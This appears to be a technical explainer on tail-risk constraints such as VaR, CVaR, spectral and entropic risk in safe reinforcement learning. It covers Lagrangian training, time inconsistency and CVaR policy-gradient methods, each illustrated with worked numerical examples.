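# Tail-risk constraints in safe reinforcement learning and whether they transfer across application domains

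## What is a tail-risk constraint, and why limit more than the average?

A tail-risk constraint is a training rule in reinforcement learning that limits how bad a learned policy's worst outcomes may be. The "tail" is the small share of runs with the worst outcomes. Ordinary safe reinforcement learning limits only how bad outcomes are on average. Researchers developed most tail constraints on simulated robots and have since proposed them for physical robots, self-driving cars and language models, so it matters whether a limit that holds in a simulator also holds outside it.

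Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats it as a framework for making sequences of decisions under uncertainty, where consequences may be delayed. The program observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes the new situation. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and it is now usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of the task. Over many episodes, training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

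A robot rewarded only for reaching a goal quickly may learn to drive through whatever is in its way, because the reward doesn't account for damage. Engineers can sometimes forbid the dangerous actions, but often nobody can list them in advance, so the robot has to learn what to avoid.

### A budget for cost

The usual remedy is a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events and is kept separate from the reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated running tasks in which a robot incurs a cost of 1 at every time step in which it exceeds a speed limit. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the budget, written d, is 25, so the robot may speed for up to 25 steps per episode. That budget could apply to the average over episodes, to nearly all episodes or to every episode, and these are very different requirements.

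The standard formulation applies it to the average. A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task: the possible situations, the available actions, the reward for each step, and the probability of each next situation given the present situation and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a budget. Let R be the total reward of an episode and C its total cost. Both vary from one episode to the next, because chance enters through the starting position, the environment and often the policy's own choices. The problem is then to find the policy that will

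maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. The condition on the right is the mean constraint.

Most algorithms for this problem use a device from classical optimisation, the Lagrangian. It folds the constraint into the objective with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ (E[C] − d)

Here π is the policy. Training alternates between two steps. The first changes the policy so as to raise L, which means trading reward against cost at a rate of λ units of reward per unit of cost. The second moves the multiplier:

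λ ← max(0, λ + η (E[C] − d))

where η is a small step size, and where an average over recent episodes stands in for E[C]. As long as the average cost exceeds the budget, λ grows and cost weighs more heavily in the next policy step. Once the average drops below the budget, λ shrinks, and it can shrink to zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe λ as a learned penalty coefficient, and they put the method's popularity down to its simplicity and effectiveness. It is no guarantee, though. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, with neural networks the Lagrangian is an optimisation procedure that may fail to satisfy even the mean constraint.

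### What the mean leaves out

Tetteh and Fleming give a small example of what can go wrong even if the procedure succeeds. Suppose the budget is 25, and out of 100 episodes, 90 cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each. The mean cost is 10, which is well within the budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

A second policy incurs a cost of exactly 10 in every episode. The two policies are not equally safe, but the Lagrangian treats them the same way. E[C] − d is −15 for both, so with a step size of 0.01, λ falls by 0.15 and the penalty on cost shrinks. The policy step also penalizes both by the same average amount, 10λ, because it multiplies every unit of cost by λ, whether the episode is disastrous or harmless.

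How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) discusses constraints that keep a structure safe or prevent bankruptcy, and asks of such a constraint, "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?" He accepts expectations for long-run operation, where ups and downs can safely cancel out. Wear on a robot's joints, an example that Stooke and colleagues use, arguably fits that case, because the owner pays for the total wear and the mean measures that total. A collision is different, because trips without one do not offset the harm to a person the robot hits.

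A tail constraint is stricter than a limit on the average but less strict than requiring every possible episode to stay within budget. Rockafellar objects that the strictest requirement may leave no acceptable choice. For example, it may be impossible to design a building that withstands any conceivable earthquake, so the designer has to balance practicality against the chance of an extreme event.

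### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures of the tail recur throughout the field. Both need a choice of how large the tail is. Let α be the worst fraction of episodes by cost, so that α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. (Many papers, especially in finance, give the confidence level 1 − α instead and write 0.9 for the same thing.)

Value at risk, or VaR, is the cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. More exactly, it is the smallest number with that property:

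VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. With 100 recorded episodes and α = 0.1, it is the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes. The most common form of tail constraint is a limit on CVaR, written CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR at α = 0.1 is within the cost budget.

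In the example, 90% of episodes have zero cost, so P(C ≤ 0) is 0.9 and the VaR at α = 0.1 is 0. The ten worst episodes each have a cost of 100, so the CVaR is 100. A limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, which caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the budget. This policy exceeds the budget in exactly 10% of its episodes, so it satisfies both the mean constraint and a chance constraint at 10%, but it violates the limit on CVaR.

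The example also shows why CVaR must be defined carefully. A common shortcut is to average all outcomes at or above VaR. Here VaR is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the shortcut averages all the episodes and gives the mean, 10. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) warn against this error in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. The shortcut works for smooth distributions, but when many outcomes share one value, the correct calculation may have to count only some of them. At α = 0.2, for instance, the worst 20 episodes are the ten that cost 100 and ten of the ninety that cost nothing, so CVaR is 50.

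| Worst fraction α | VaR | CVaR | CVaR within a budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 25 | yes, just |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | no |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | no |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | no |

As α shrinks, CVaR rises steadily from the mean (at α = 1) towards the worst possible cost. VaR stays at 0 until α drops below 0.1, then jumps to 100, so a designer relying on VaR would judge the same policy safe at α = 0.1 and unsafe at α = 0.09. The table also shows that calling a policy "tail-safe" means little unless α is specified.

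There is another formula for CVaR, less intuitive but more useful to an algorithm:

CVaR_α(C) = min over v of { v + E[max(0, C − v)] / α }

The variable v is a trial threshold. The second term is the average amount by which cost exceeds v, counting zero when it does not, multiplied by 1/α. In the example at α = 0.1, setting v = 0 gives 0 + 10/0.1 = 100, and setting v = 50 gives 50 + 5/0.1, also 100. Any v from 0 to 100 gives 100, and any other v gives more. The minimum, 100, is therefore the CVaR, and the lowest v that attains it, 0, is the VaR. An algorithm can find both in one minimisation, without first identifying which episodes belong to the tail.

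Another weakness of VaR is that it ignores how bad the bad episodes are. If the cost of each of the ten bad episodes rises from 100 to 250, VaR at α = 0.1 is still 0 and the mean rises to 25, which is still within budget, but CVaR rises to 250. Sarykalin and colleagues see some benefit in this, since VaR estimates are statistically more stable and it may be sensible to ignore the extremes where data on them are poor. That trade-off is less appealing for a safety limit, whose purpose is to control the extremes.

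That modified example has the highest CVaR that a mean constraint permits. If costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most ten times the mean. A policy that meets a mean budget of 25 therefore cannot have a CVaR above 250. More generally, a mean constraint limits CVaR only to 1/α times the budget. Policies can exceed even this limit in practice when they also violate the mean constraint. Tetteh and Fleming measured CVaRs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget for standard algorithms on simulated navigation.

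A tail-risk constraint still does not guarantee that every episode is safe. The policy in the example could meet the constraint by reducing the cost of each of the ten bad episodes to 25. It could also leave their cost at 100 but make them rarer, at most one in 40, since the worst tenth would then average 25. In the second case, some episodes would still cost four times the budget, which the constraint allows.

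### From portfolios to policies

CVaR comes from finance, where VaR was already a standard measure of how much a bank or fund might lose. The VaR of two holdings together can be greater than the sum of their separate VaRs, so diversifying can appear to increase risk. In the running example, two independent robots that both follow the 90/10 policy each have a VaR of 0 at α = 0.1. But the chance that at least one of them has a bad episode is 19%, so the VaR of their combined cost is 100. CVaR avoids this problem because it is 100 for each robot and 110 for the pair, well below the sum of 200.

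Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999, published in 2000) made CVaR practical to optimise by supplying the minimisation formula above in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They assumed smooth distributions for simplicity and dealt with cases like the 90/10 example in a later paper. They tested the formula on portfolios of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company stocks, looking for the mix with the lowest CVaR among those with an expected return of at least 1.1% a month. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, by Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, extended the technique to the reverse problem of maximising expected return while keeping CVaR under a limit. This becomes a tail-constrained reinforcement learning problem when the portfolio is replaced with a policy and the return with reward.

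The difference between those two financial problems also applies in reinforcement learning. A tail *objective* is to make the tail as good as possible. It often concerns reward, for instance maximising the average return of the worst 10% of episodes. A tail *constraint* sets a level that the tail may not exceed, and below that level the policy can maximise average reward. A delivery robot that is slow on its worst days but harms nobody scores badly under a tail objective on reward, whereas its slowness does not count under a tail constraint on cost.

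Rockafellar holds that there should be no conceptual distinction between objectives and constraints under uncertainty, and mathematically, adding a variable is enough to turn any objective into a constraint. In practice, a constraint differs because the designer has to specify a limit in the units of the harm itself, such as 25 speeding steps, which an engineer or a regulator can argue about.

Reinforcement learning researchers used tail risk as an objective before they used it as a constraint. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) traces work on risk-sensitive decision processes back to 1972 and describes a large literature on optimising risk measures, but only a few studies that used them as constraints. It formulates two constrained problems, one with a limit on CVaR and one with a chance constraint, and gives algorithms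 for both.

For CVaR, their main change to the Lagrangian method was to update the multiplier using the estimated CVaR minus the limit, instead of the mean minus the limit. In the 90/10 example, the violation is then +75 instead of −15, so λ goes up. They also gave some of their policies an extra input that tracks the cost so far in the episode, because the right action under a tail limit can depend on how much of the budget is gone. They proved that the algorithms converge, under technical assumptions, to policies that are locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves them. They tested the algorithms outside robotics, on a problem of when to stop and accept an offered price and on a system that chooses online advertisements, where the aim was to keep revenue in bad cases above a yearly target.

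### Penalties, and safety while learning

An engineer can also discourage unsafe acts by subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of cost. The program then maximises E[R] − λE[C], with λ picked by hand. Like the mean constraint, this accounts only for the average cost, and it also leaves the engineer to guess the weight. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares a learned multiplier with several fixed ones on a task with temperature limits. Small fixed weights, such as 0.1 and 0.2, led to high violation costs, while the learned multiplier produced the lowest rate of violations without manual tuning. That result covers one plant and one algorithm, but choosing a weight is difficult in general because the engineer knows how much violation is tolerable and has no direct way of knowing which weight produces it.

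Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, penalise only the episodes that go over budget. The policy must therefore observe its running cost to tell when it is about to exceed the budget. This penalty does distinguish the two policies with mean cost 10. The policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode receives no penalty, while the 90/10 policy is penalised by 100λ in each of its ten over-budget episodes.

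Jiang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a toy problem that has three routes and a cost budget of 4. Two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty also applies to the permitted route, so λ has to reach 2.6 before the policy favours that route. If the penalty applies only to the forbidden routes, a λ of 1.1 is enough. They also prove, for a variant of their scheme, that the best policy under any given penalty weight is also the best policy under some limit on the expected overshoot of the budget. (They call this limit CVaR, but expected overshoot is a different quantity.) A penalty of the right shape can therefore act as a tail constraint. But it doesn't let the user set the limit directly in units of harm, because the limit that corresponds to a given weight depends on the task.

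The constraints above apply to the final policy, so they don't ensure safety *during* training. Stooke and colleagues state a stronger requirement, that every policy from the first to the last should keep its expected cost within d. Lagrangian methods tend to violate it. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it grows for as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost far below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, the cost rises above the limit again, and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues recorded these swings throughout the training of a simulated four-legged robot. They damped them by making the multiplier also depend on the current size of the violation and its rate of change, as in an industrial controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents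 a more general controller that includes both the classic update and theirs as special cases.

Damping reduces the violations but does not eliminate them. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety is crucial during training. A tail limit does not by itself change this. The convergence proof for the algorithms of Chow and colleagues requires the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the policy may change many times before the penalty takes full effect. This does no damage in a simulator, but a robot learning the same way on a factory floor could cause damage long before the constraint began to hold.

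## Which tail measures are used, and what does each one guarantee?

Suppose the budget is again 25, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%. Its mean cost is 25, so it just meets the mean constraint. It exceeds the budget in 5% of episodes, so it also meets a chance constraint at 5%. But among its worst 10% of episodes, half have a cost of 500 and half have a cost of 0, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 250, ten times the budget. Whether this policy counts as safe depends on the measure, and researchers have proposed several besides these three.

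### Chance constraints and CVaR

Like VaR, a chance constraint ignores how far over budget the bad episodes go, so the policy would still meet the 5% limit if they cost 5,000. (Some algorithms bound the probability of going over budget from the mean and variance of cost, using Cantelli's inequality, instead of estimating it directly.)

A limit on CVaR implies the chance constraint with the same α. If more than a fraction α of episodes have costs above d, then every episode in the worst fraction α does too, so their average cost exceeds d and the policy violates the CVaR limit. Sarykalin and colleagues express the same fact by saying that VaR is a lower bound for CVaR at the same level. The reverse implication does not hold, since the 95/5 policy easily meets a chance constraint at 10% but violates the CVaR limit.

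The CVaR limit also restricts how often costs can far exceed the budget. If costs are never negative, at most a fraction α/k of episodes can cost k times the budget or more, because otherwise those episodes alone would push the tail average above d. A cost of 500 is 20 times the budget, so at α = 0.1 it can occur in at most 0.5% of episodes. The mean constraint allows up to 1/k, or 5%, and the 95/5 policy reaches that limit.

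### Weighting the whole distribution

CVaR gives equal weight to every episode in the tail and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure lets the designer choose the weights. Sort the episodes from cheapest to most expensive, and let Q(u) be the cost at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1. Q(u) is called a quantile, and the spectral risk is a weighted average of quantiles:

ρ(C) = ∫ Q(u) σ(u) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

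The weight σ(u) is never negative, never decreases as u rises, and integrates to 1. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses such a weighting to connect the familiar constraints. Equal weight everywhere gives the mean, equal weight on the worst fraction α gives CVaR, and all the weight at the top gives a limit on the highest possible cost. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses a smoother weight. At α = 0.1 this weight is 10u⁹, which gives the 95/5 policy a risk of 201. That is lower than the CVaR because some of the weight falls on lower-cost episodes outside the worst tenth.

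Every spectral measure is an average of CVaRs at different values of α, as Moghimi and Ku (2025) explain in *Beyond CVaR*. For example, a designer could limit an equal mixture of the mean and the CVaR at α = 0.1. The limit applies only to the mixture, so with a limit of 25, the CVaR itself can still reach about 45.

Optimized certainty equivalents are another family, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007) revisited in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* after introducing it in 1986. For costs, they have the form

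ρ(C) = min over t of { t + E[g(C − t)] }

Here t is an amount of cost provided for in advance, and g sets the price of any difference between that amount and the actual cost. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, note that CVaR is the special case g(x) = max(0, x)/α, which is the minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. The choice g(x) = x gives the mean. Choosing g(x) = (e^(βx) − 1)/β gives the entropic risk, which simplifies to

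ρ(C) = (1/β) log E[e^(βC)]

The parameter β sets the aversion to risk. Entropic risk approaches the mean cost as β approaches zero, and the worst possible cost as β grows. For the 95/5 policy, entropic risk is 32 at β = 0.001 and 212 at β = 0.01.

If the entropic risk is at most d, the probability of a cost of d + x or more is at most e^(−βx), which shrinks exponentially as x grows. At x = 0 the bound is 1, so it doesn't limit how often the cost exceeds d. For example, a policy that costs 26 in 90% of episodes and 10 in the rest has an entropic risk of 24.5 at β = 0.01, so it meets a limit of 25 even though most episodes exceed it. The parameter β is also harder to choose than α, because its meaning changes with the units of cost.

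### Dominance and almost-sure limits

An almost-sure limit, written P(C ≤ d) = 1, requires every episode to stay within budget. The 95/5 policy could meet it only if all its bad episodes came down to 25.

First-order stochastic dominance compares the policy with a reference policy instead of a budget. For every level z, the new policy must be no more likely than the reference to incur a cost above z. Equivalently, none of its cost quantiles may be higher than the reference's. If the new policy meets this constraint, its mean cost, its CVaR at every α and all its spectral risk measures are also no higher than the reference's. This is a strong guarantee of relative safety, but if the reference policy is dangerous, the new one may be too.

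Dominance also leaves many pairs of policies unranked. A policy that costs 1 in every episode doesn't dominate the 95/5 policy, because its chance of a cost above zero is 100% rather than 5%, although most people would consider it far safer. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026), which applies the idea to language models, replaces strict dominance with a condition that is easier to optimise. It adds up the improvements over all quantiles where the new policy is better and requires a minimum total. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't certify dominance. For example, a policy that costs 5,000 in 2% of episodes and nothing otherwise scores an improvement of 15 over the 95/5 policy, even though its mean cost is four times as high.

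The constraints differ most in how they treat severity. The table shows the largest fraction of bad episodes that each constraint allows when a policy has zero cost in all other episodes.

| Constraint | Result for the 95/5 policy | Bad episodes allowed if each costs 500 | Bad episodes allowed if each costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 25 | 25, met | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of exceeding 25 at most 5% | 5%, met | 5% | 5% |
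| CVaR at most 25, α = 0.1 | 250, violated | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Spectral risk at most 25, weight 10u⁹ | 201, violated | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Entropic risk at most 25, β = 0.01 | 212, violated | 0.2% | practically none |
| Dominance, with the 95/5 policy as reference | met, as the two are equal | 5% | none |
| Almost-sure limit of 25 | 500, violated | none | none |

Under a CVaR constraint, bad episodes with ten times the cost must be ten times as rare. An entropic risk constraint at this β allows almost none of them, so the result can depend heavily on the most extreme cost the simulator happens to produce.

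### Whole episodes, discounted cost and single steps

Two papers can both limit CVaR to 25 but constrain different quantities, because they add up cost differently. So far, C has been the plain total for an episode. Kim and colleagues, like many others, use a discounted total, which multiplies a cost incurred t steps into the episode by γ^t, for a discount factor γ just below 1. Discounting makes long tasks easier to analyze mathematically, but it changes what the budget limits. With γ = 0.99, a robot that speeds through the second half of a 1,000-step episode has a plain total of 500 but a discounted total of about 0.65.

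Other algorithms train a distributional critic, a network that predicts the whole distribution of future cost from a given state, and calculate the CVaR of each prediction. Kim and colleagues report that some constrained methods then average these state-wise CVaRs to approximate the risk of the whole episode. The approximation can be poor. Suppose the cost of the 95/5 policy depends only on the starting position, and is always 0 from 95% of positions and always 500 from the other 5%. The state-wise CVaRs are then 0 and 500, and their average across starting positions is 25, which is the mean cost, whereas the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 250.

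Lee and colleagues pool the steps that a policy takes and limit the CVaR of the reward or cost at a single step. For a fixed threshold t, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, so existing algorithms can solve it. The measure captures severe individual steps that an episode total can hide. For example, one blow of cost 25 has the same total as 25 light contacts of cost 1 each. In a 1,000-step episode without discounting, the step-level CVaR at α = 0.01 is 2.5 for the blow and 1 for the contacts.

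Step-level CVaR does not show whether harm is concentrated in a few episodes. For example, assume that each episode has 1,000 steps and each speeding step has a cost of 1. If the 95/5 policy speeds for 500 steps in 5% of episodes and never in the rest, it speeds in 2.5% of all steps, as does a policy that speeds for exactly 25 steps in every episode. At α = 0.1, both policies have a step-level CVaR of 0.25, but their episode-level CVaRs are 250 and 25, respectively.

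### Static and nested risk

A static risk measure is applied once to the whole episode, from the start, while a nested one is applied at every step, working backwards from the end. The choice matters because the action that static CVaR ranks best when planning ahead can differ from the one it ranks best when the agent reaches that step.

Suppose a delivery robot finds its road blocked in 10% of episodes and otherwise incurs no cost. At the obstacle it can take a detour, which always costs 30, or squeeze past, which costs 200 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. CVaR at α = 0.1 must not exceed 25. Calculated from the start of the episode, the detour has a CVaR of 30 and breaks the limit. Squeezing past costs 200 in 1% of all episodes, so its CVaR is 20 and it meets the limit. Once the robot reaches the obstacle, the preference reverses under the same measure and α, because the worst tenth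 of possible outcomes then costs 200 for squeezing past and 30 for the detour.

This is called time inconsistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) states the requirement that static CVaR violates. If two plans incur the same loss now, and the first is no riskier than the second from the next step onwards, the first must also be no riskier as judged now. Under some basic conditions, only nested measures satisfy this requirement.

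A nested CVaR treats the risk at the obstacle as a cost, then takes the CVaR of that cost from the start. This gives 200 for squeezing past and 30 for the detour, so the preference no longer changes. But 200 is the average over the worst tenth of the worst tenth, or 1% of episodes, and both options now exceed the limit of 25. With three random stages the tail can shrink to 0.1% of episodes, and over a long task the measure can approach the worst case.

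Entropic risk is an exception when there is no discounting, because its static and nested versions then agree. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) shows that with discounting, the static version corresponds to a β that shrinks by the factor γ at every step, while the nested version keeps β fixed. The nested value is therefore more conservative, and the worst-case bound on the gap between the two grows with the length of the task.

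A limit on a static measure is easier for people to understand. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) names interpretability as the main appeal of static measures and describes nested ones as typically hard to interpret. A fleet operator who has to report on the worst 10% of trips needs the static measure. A pedestrian standing beside the obstacle has more reason to prefer the nested measure, because trips on which the road was clear don't protect that person.

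Some algorithms apply CVaR with a fixed α to the predicted future at each step and choose the action that looks best. Moghimi and Ku, citing earlier work by Lim and Malik, warn that the resulting policies are optimal for neither static nor dynamic risk. In the example, such a robot would take the detour and break a static limit it could have met.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how to keep the static measure and still plan step by step. (Average value at risk is another name for CVaR.) They start from the minimisation formula, fix its threshold v, and look for the policy with the smallest expected overshoot, E[max(0, C − v)]. To do this they add one number to the state: s, the part of the threshold that remains. It starts at v, and after a step with cost c it becomes

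s ← (s − c) / γ

The division by γ corrects for discounting. Without discounting, s is v minus the cost so far. If v is 25 and the robot has sped for 20 steps, s is 5, so the next five speeding steps don't count and every later one counts in full. The enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. An outer search then finds the best v.

In the delivery example the best v is 0, so the robot arrives at the obstacle with s = 0. From there, the expected overshoot is 20 for squeezing past and 30 for the detour, so the robot keeps to its original plan. In effect it uses α = 1 at the obstacle, because the whole tail lies on that branch. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites the general result that static CVaR is consistent with a conditional CVaR whose level varies over time, but adds that the sequence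 of levels is not easy to derive.

The outer search can take a lot of computation. Bäuerle and Ott point out that each trial value of v requires solving a complete decision problem, and that the function being minimised is generally not convex, so it may have several local minima. They solved a small casino game with five bets, an 80% chance of winning each and a starting capital of 5. At α = 0.025 the best policy was never to bet. At α = 0.877 it was to stake everything each time, which leaves the gambler with nothing in about two thirds of games.

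A tail constraint can also reduce reward much less when the policy knows its accumulated cost. Yang and colleagues compared policies on a ten-step toy problem with a cost limit of 15. Under a mean constraint, the best policy earned a reward of 15.00 whether or not it could respond to its accumulated cost. Under a CVaR constraint at α = 0.1, the best policy earned 9.40 if it ignored accumulated cost and 13.93 if it used it. A policy that responds to its accumulated cost can take risks while that cost is low and become careful as it rises, whereas one that ignores it has to be careful all the time.

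Accumulated cost has no natural upper bound, so several researchers preferred to track the current tail fraction, which always lies between 0 and 1. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this popular method can fail for CVaR, however finely the algorithm divides that range. Their counterexample uses rewards, so the tail at α = 0.5 is the lowest half of outcomes. The process starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state always gives a reward of 10. In the first, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The worst half of outcomes averages −14 with the gamble and 0 with the certain option, so the best achievable CVaR is 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

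The error arises because the method chooses the best action separately for each way of dividing the tail between the two states, while a real policy must commit to an action before that division is known. This error is dangerous because the method reports a better tail than any policy can achieve. Hau and colleagues add that the decomposition remains valid for evaluating a fixed policy, and that a similar one works for optimising VaR. Methods that track accumulated cost or reward, including the percentile-risk algorithms of Chow and colleagues, are unaffected.

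### Chance and ignorance

The calculations above all take the probabilities as known, but in practice an engineer has to estimate them. Suppose the estimate is that 5% of episodes go badly. A tail measure applied to that estimate accounts for the randomness in which episodes go badly, but not for error in the estimate itself. If the true figure were 8%, the CVaR of the example policy at α = 0.1 would be 400 instead of 250.

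Föllmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, observe that most of the literature assumes a risk measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes under one given probability model. Accounting for ignorance of the correct model takes another step, which Föllmer and Knispel call robustification. One way is to calculate the measure for every plausible distribution and keep the worst result, though someone must still decide which distributions are plausible. If the share of bad episodes could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, the robust CVaR is 400.

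CVaR offers some protection of this kind without any extra step. It equals the worst mean that can result from reweighting the outcomes so that none becomes more than 1/α times as likely. Hau and colleagues give this equivalent definition for rewards, and it also holds for costs. Suppose a policy costs 500 in 0.5% of simulated episodes and nothing otherwise, so that its CVaR at α = 0.1 is exactly 25. If bad episodes are ten times as common in the real world, it becomes the 95/5 policy, whose mean is still within the budget but whose CVaR is 250. The protection doesn't extend to kinds of accident that never occur in the simulator, because reweighting the simulated episodes can't add them.

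## How is a policy trained to keep its tail cost within a limit?

The Lagrangian method uses the recorded costs to estimate the tail cost, which is used to adjust the multiplier λ, and to work out how to change the policy to reduce the tail cost. Every episode helps with both steps under a mean constraint, but only the worst episodes do under a tail constraint, and by definition there are few of them. Algorithms for tail constraints differ mainly in how they handle this shortage of useful episodes.

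### Learning from the worst episodes

The most direct approach starts from the minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev,

CVaR_α(C) = min over v of { v + E[max(0, C − v)] / α }

and replaces the expectation with an average over N recorded episodes. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, setting v to the eleventh-highest cost attains the minimum. The second term then counts only the ten episodes with higher costs, assuming no ties.

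Lowering this number takes a policy gradient. A policy network has many adjustable parameters, and for each episode i an algorithm can compute the direction g_i in which to move them so that the actions taken in that episode become more probable. For the mean cost, it estimates

∇E[C] ≈ (1/N) Σ (C_i − b) g_i

and moves the parameters the opposite way. Here b is a baseline, such as the average cost, and actions from episodes that cost more than b become less probable. Any constant baseline gives the right answer on average. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the counterpart for CVaR. Written for costs, it is

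∇CVaR_α(C) ≈ (1/(αN)) Σ max(0, C_i − v) g_i

where v is the VaR of the batch. If v is 40, an episode that cost 45 has a weight of 5, one that cost 140 has a weight of 100, and one that cost 39 has no weight at all. A single disaster can therefore determine the direction of the whole update.

The baseline must now be VaR, because a change of policy also changes which episodes make up the worst tenth, and subtracting VaR accounts for that. Tamar and colleagues warn against applying the ordinary gradient to the worst episodes without subtracting VaR. The resulting error does not vanish as N grows, and they give an example in which it can be arbitrarily large. Their estimator has a small bias because v comes from the same batch, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They used the estimator to train a risk-sensitive controller for Tetris and noted that it extends to constraints through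 standard penalty methods. In the Lagrangian version, each policy step follows the reward gradient minus λ times the CVaR gradient.

The drawback is that the CVaR gradient is noisy, because with α = 0.1, 90 of every 100 episodes contribute nothing to it. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) puts the loss of sample efficiency at a factor of 1/α. One of its tasks has α = 0.01 and batches of 400 episodes, so a standard CVaR gradient would use about four episodes per batch.

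One remedy is to make bad conditions more common in training and then weight the episodes to correct for it. If ice appears on the road in 10% of ordinary episodes and a sampler raises that to 40%, each icy episode gets a weight of 1/4 and each dry one a weight of 1.5. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α, which would make up for the whole loss. No sampler achieves that exactly, but theirs learns which conditions produce the worst episodes and samples them more often as training goes on. It still draws a fifth of each batch from the original conditions in case the dangerous ones change. The engineer must be able to set the conditions, which is easy in a simulator but only partly possible elsewhere, for instance by choosing when a test car drives.

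### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues describe a second problem, "blindness to success", that more data does not fix. In their example, an agent in a maze earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. A short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and, when present, deducts an average of 32 points. The short route has the better mean return, but a longer route around the guard has the better CVaR at α = 0.05, where the tail is here the lowest 5% of returns.

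An agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient took the long route in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the gradient never included them. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes, and each of them returned exactly −32. VaR was therefore also −32, which gave every tail episode a weight of zero. The gradient vanished, and the policy stopped changing.

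Larger batches make the trap harder to escape. If a fraction β of episodes share the same worst return, and β is larger than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per batch, that is less than one in ten million even over a million updates.

Greenberg and colleagues start training at α = 1, where the objective is the ordinary mean, and lower α to its target over the first 80% of training, so the gradient includes successful episodes early on. This schedule failed by itself because an agent that begins by maximising the mean learns the short route. The sampler alone also failed because the agent did not learn from successful episodes. With both, the agent encountered guards often, learned from its own successes, and learned the long route.

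Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, attribute part of the inefficiency to late feedback. Methods that build on Bäuerle and Ott's enlarged state typically give the agent one signal, at the end of the episode, and in most episodes that signal is zero. Kim and Min instead train one network to predict the probability that an episode will end in the tail, and a second to predict the return the episode contributes if it does. They multiply each step's reward by that probability, so a reward of 5 counts as 1 if the episode has a 20% chance of ending in the tail. They also vary the starting threshold at random so that the agent takes more risk in some episodes than in others and doesn't settle too early on an overly cautious policy.

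*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a gradient for VaR to the one for CVaR. It trains a network to predict quantiles of the future return and, in each episode, optimizes the quantile at a level drawn at random between 0 and α. CVaR is the average of VaR over those levels, so the two gradients have the same objective.

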